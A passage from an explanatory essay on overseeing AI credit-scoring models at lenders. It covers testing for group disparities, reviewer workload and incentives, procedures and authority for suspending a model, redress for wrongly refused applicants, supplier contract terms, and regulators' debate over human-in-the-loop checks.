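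The difference between the groups is much clearer. Reviewers approved applicants in group A two and a half times as often, and a gap this large would almost never arise by chance (z is about 4.6). It could have several causes, so the lender should next compare applicants with similar scores. Suppose 1,250 people in group A but only 250 in group B were within 20 points of the cut-off. If reviewers approved 8% of the people in that range and nobody outside it, they would have approved exactly 100 and 20. The lender would then have to ask whether the score underestimates group B.

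It should also count phone calls. Perhaps reviewers contacted 400 applicants in group A (20%) and 80 in group B (8%), and approved a quarter of those they contacted in each group. That would also produce 100 and 20 approvals. The reviewers would have treated people alike once they had spoken to them, but given applicants in group B a chance to explain less than half as often. A rule that everyone with the same gap in their file gets a call would correct this disparity.

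If neither explanation fits, the lender can take 200 refusals at random from each group and have people reassess them without seeing the first decision or the applicant's group. Suppose they would approve 12 in group A and 28 in group B. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance and would suggest that the first reviewers were stricter with group B. The lender should also break down the overrides by reviewer, since one person may account for most of the gap, and check whether high-side overrides affect group B more often.

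Default rates by group cannot answer this question. One default among 20 borrowers is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The rates also exclude the 2,880 people who got no loan, and they don't show which borrowers went without essentials to repay.

### Authority, workload and pay

A team may do badly in these checks because of its working conditions. Züger and colleagues used interviews to identify seven factors that affect the staff who decide on loans in German banks, and another seven in the technical system. They did not measure how much each factor matters, but a lender can use the list to decide what to inspect.

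The researchers caution that letting the risk analysts use their own judgment does not guarantee better decisions, and that a bank has to design this freedom deliberately. A lender could state which of its own rules a reviewer may set aside, up to what loan size and with what evidence. Reviewers who must ask a manager before every override have less authority than their job description suggests.

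Training has to cover the system as well as credit. The researchers suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep explaining it to everyone involved. Experienced staff need training too. One credit risk expert said that a person with ten years in the job knows very quickly where to look, but the researchers point out that routine can lead to errors and bias. Most interviewees considered human expertise superior to the system, while others trusted the system because they thought it was more objective.

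Reviewers' workload may increase as banks cut staff. According to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts in May 2026 on the assumption that AI would shrink its middle and back offices. If the example lender kept four of its six reviewers and still had them review 2,250 files a month, the time per file would fall from 20 minutes to about 13. Reviewers would probably drop the phone call first. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an eight-month study at a US technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but also brought fatigue and weaker decisions. Loan reviewers do different work, but they too would have more machine output to check in the same hours.

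Züger and colleagues expect staff to take more risks if their promotion or pay depends on the volume of credit they grant, and to be more cautious if it depends on accurate forecasts. The Financial Stability Board recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight. A lender could do this by judging reviewers on planted files of both kinds and on blind second reviews, without setting targets for approvals or files per hour.

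If a lender counts only defaults as mistakes, nobody has a reason to report a wrongly refused applicant or a discriminatory rule. Good reviewers can also look bad, because at the 7.5% default rate in the log, someone who approves 20 applicants by override has a 79% chance of at least one default. The lender should therefore judge an override by the evidence the reviewer had at the time.

Reviewers also need to be independent of sales. An adviser who meets the applicant can easily learn about a new job or a pension, but may also want to close the sale. The adviser can collect the facts and documents, and an analyst who reports to the head of credit risk can make the decision. The Financial Stability Board also recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch not be those who designed it.

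### Who may suspend a model

Sometimes the model is at fault even though the reviewers are doing their job. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reports that US bank examiners have begun asking lenders whether they have a kill switch, a way to shut a system down. In September 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). He was concerned about the stability of the financial system, but a lender also needs to be able to shut a system down to protect its applicants.

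Switching off the whole system would also cause harm. The example lender's 10,000 monthly applications would take 3,333 hours to review by hand, and its six reviewers have 750 hours. They could decide 2,250 applications, leaving 7,750 people waiting. The Financial Stability Board also uses "kill switch" for partial measures, in which people take over from a system step by step. If the fault affects only the 60 applications with benefit income, staff can review them in 20 hours.

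The right response depends on the evidence. In the Board's scheme, mildly worrying results call for more testing and closer monitoring, while poor results can mean updating, rebuilding or retiring the model. A lender can limit the model to lower-risk uses or add human checks in the meantime. For a credit model, the rules might look like this:

| Evidence | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
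| One confirmed fault in a rule or data feed | Staff decide the affected applications from the same day | Duty manager in credit risk |
| Approval gap that chance does not explain | Blind second reviews; suspend the input responsible if they reveal wrong refusals | Credit risk and compliance together |
| Early missed payments well above the forecast | Refer more approvals, or use the model only for small loans | Head of credit risk |
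| Results that nobody can reproduce | Return to the last tested version | Head of credit risk |

The first row requires very little evidence because the response is narrow and easy to undo. The third row uses early missed payments because waiting 12 months for defaults would let the system approve another 66,000 loans. Any reviewer should be able to report a fault directly to the duty manager, and the sales department should have no veto. A different person should rerun the cases that exposed the fault before approving the restart.

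### Pending and past applicants

When a lender suspends a model, some applicants are still waiting for an answer. The lender should hold back automatic declines that the fault may have affected, delay signing doubtful approvals, tell these applicants about the delay, and invite them to send documents. In the United States, the 30-day limit for notifying an applicant still applies when a model fails, so reviewers should start with the oldest applications.

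People the lender has already refused are harder to help because most will never complain. If the benefit fault began in March and somebody found it at the end of August, it affected about 360 people. The lender can identify them only if it has kept each application's inputs and a record of the model version that scored it. It can then rerun all 360 applications with the correct income and write to the people whose result changes. Their circumstances may have changed since they applied, so the letter should offer a fresh assessment rather than promise a loan.

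Some wrongly refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere. A woman borrowing 9,000 euros over four years would have paid 220 euros a month at 8%. If another lender charges her 14%, she pays 246, or about 1,250 euros more in total. A new offer lets her refinance but doesn't return what she has already overpaid, so the lender should consider compensating her. Borrowers wrongly approved because of a fault need relief such as lower instalments or a waiver of interest, because demanding the money back early would increase the harm. The lender should also correct any refusal notices that gave a false reason.

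### Contracts with outside suppliers

A lender may be unable to do any of this with a model it rents. If the supplier stores the inputs and deletes them after 90 days, the lender cannot find the applicants it refused in March. The Financial Stability Board wants contracts to provide for monitoring, access to information, audits, business continuity and termination. A lender that wants to be able to suspend a supplier's model would need at least these terms:

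- It can stop using the model immediately, without the supplier's consent or a penalty.
- The supplier announces changes in advance and keeps the previous version available.
- The lender receives the inputs, output and version number for every decision, in a form it can use without the supplier.
- It can audit the supplier and any subcontractor whose data or software affects the score.
- The supplier helps to rerun past decisions after a fault, even if the contract has ended.

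US examiners already ask whether subcontractors meet the same standards as the bank, according to Sexton. Small lenders may lack the bargaining power to get all five terms. The Board suggests pooled audits, in which several institutions share the work. It also suggests extra testing or closer human oversight when a supplier discloses too little. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, the lender can refuse to use the product.

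The lender also needs a fallback, such as another supplier, an old scorecard or a manual process, and should practise switching to it in advance. Without a fallback, the right to terminate a contract within an hour is of little use, because the lender can't decide the next morning's applications.

### A person at every step or an accountable firm

Supervisors disagree about how much of this checking people should do. In May 2026 Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. The Business Times reports that she wanted checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. In the same month, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more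 important to retain overall accountability.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* in June that it was unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does, and that finance might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026) saw a potential shift in the Bank's position, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Some firms already held a similar view. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms also have a financial interest in reducing human checks.

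The two sides are closer on lending than they first appear. Breeden's examples were agents that trade in financial markets or pay for a customer's shopping, but a loan applicant can usually wait a day for an answer. The Financial Stability Board's own report (2026) recommends considering human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and it gives appeals against loan refusals as an example of human oversight. The Board does not treat these practices as binding or intend them to become an international standard, and it planned to publish the final version of the report in October 2026. Merkeviciute made her comments in an interview and was not announcing a rule either.

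The argument for human checks is stronger for credit than for trading, but extra checks help only if the reviewers do not all make the same mistakes. If three people rely on the same machine-written summary and it omits a pension, the second and third reviewers will miss the pension too. Each person may also assume that another has opened the bank statements. Even excellent reviewers who look only at single files would not see that the lender refuses one group more often than others.

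An executive who answers for the whole system can see that pattern if somebody measures it. But she will not notice one man with severance pay among 3,000 declined applications, and she usually learns of a fault after it has harmed people. Her accountability can also be weaker than it appears. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that responsibility for AI systems and knowledge about them are often spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, adds that good governance does not always show why relying on a particular output was justified. He wants institutions to keep evidence of that justification for important decisions.

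Both arrangements can miss the borrower who is 70 euros short every month. Reviewers who check only her credit risk will find a low default score and a clean record. She also counts as a success in the executive's figures because she pays every instalment on time.
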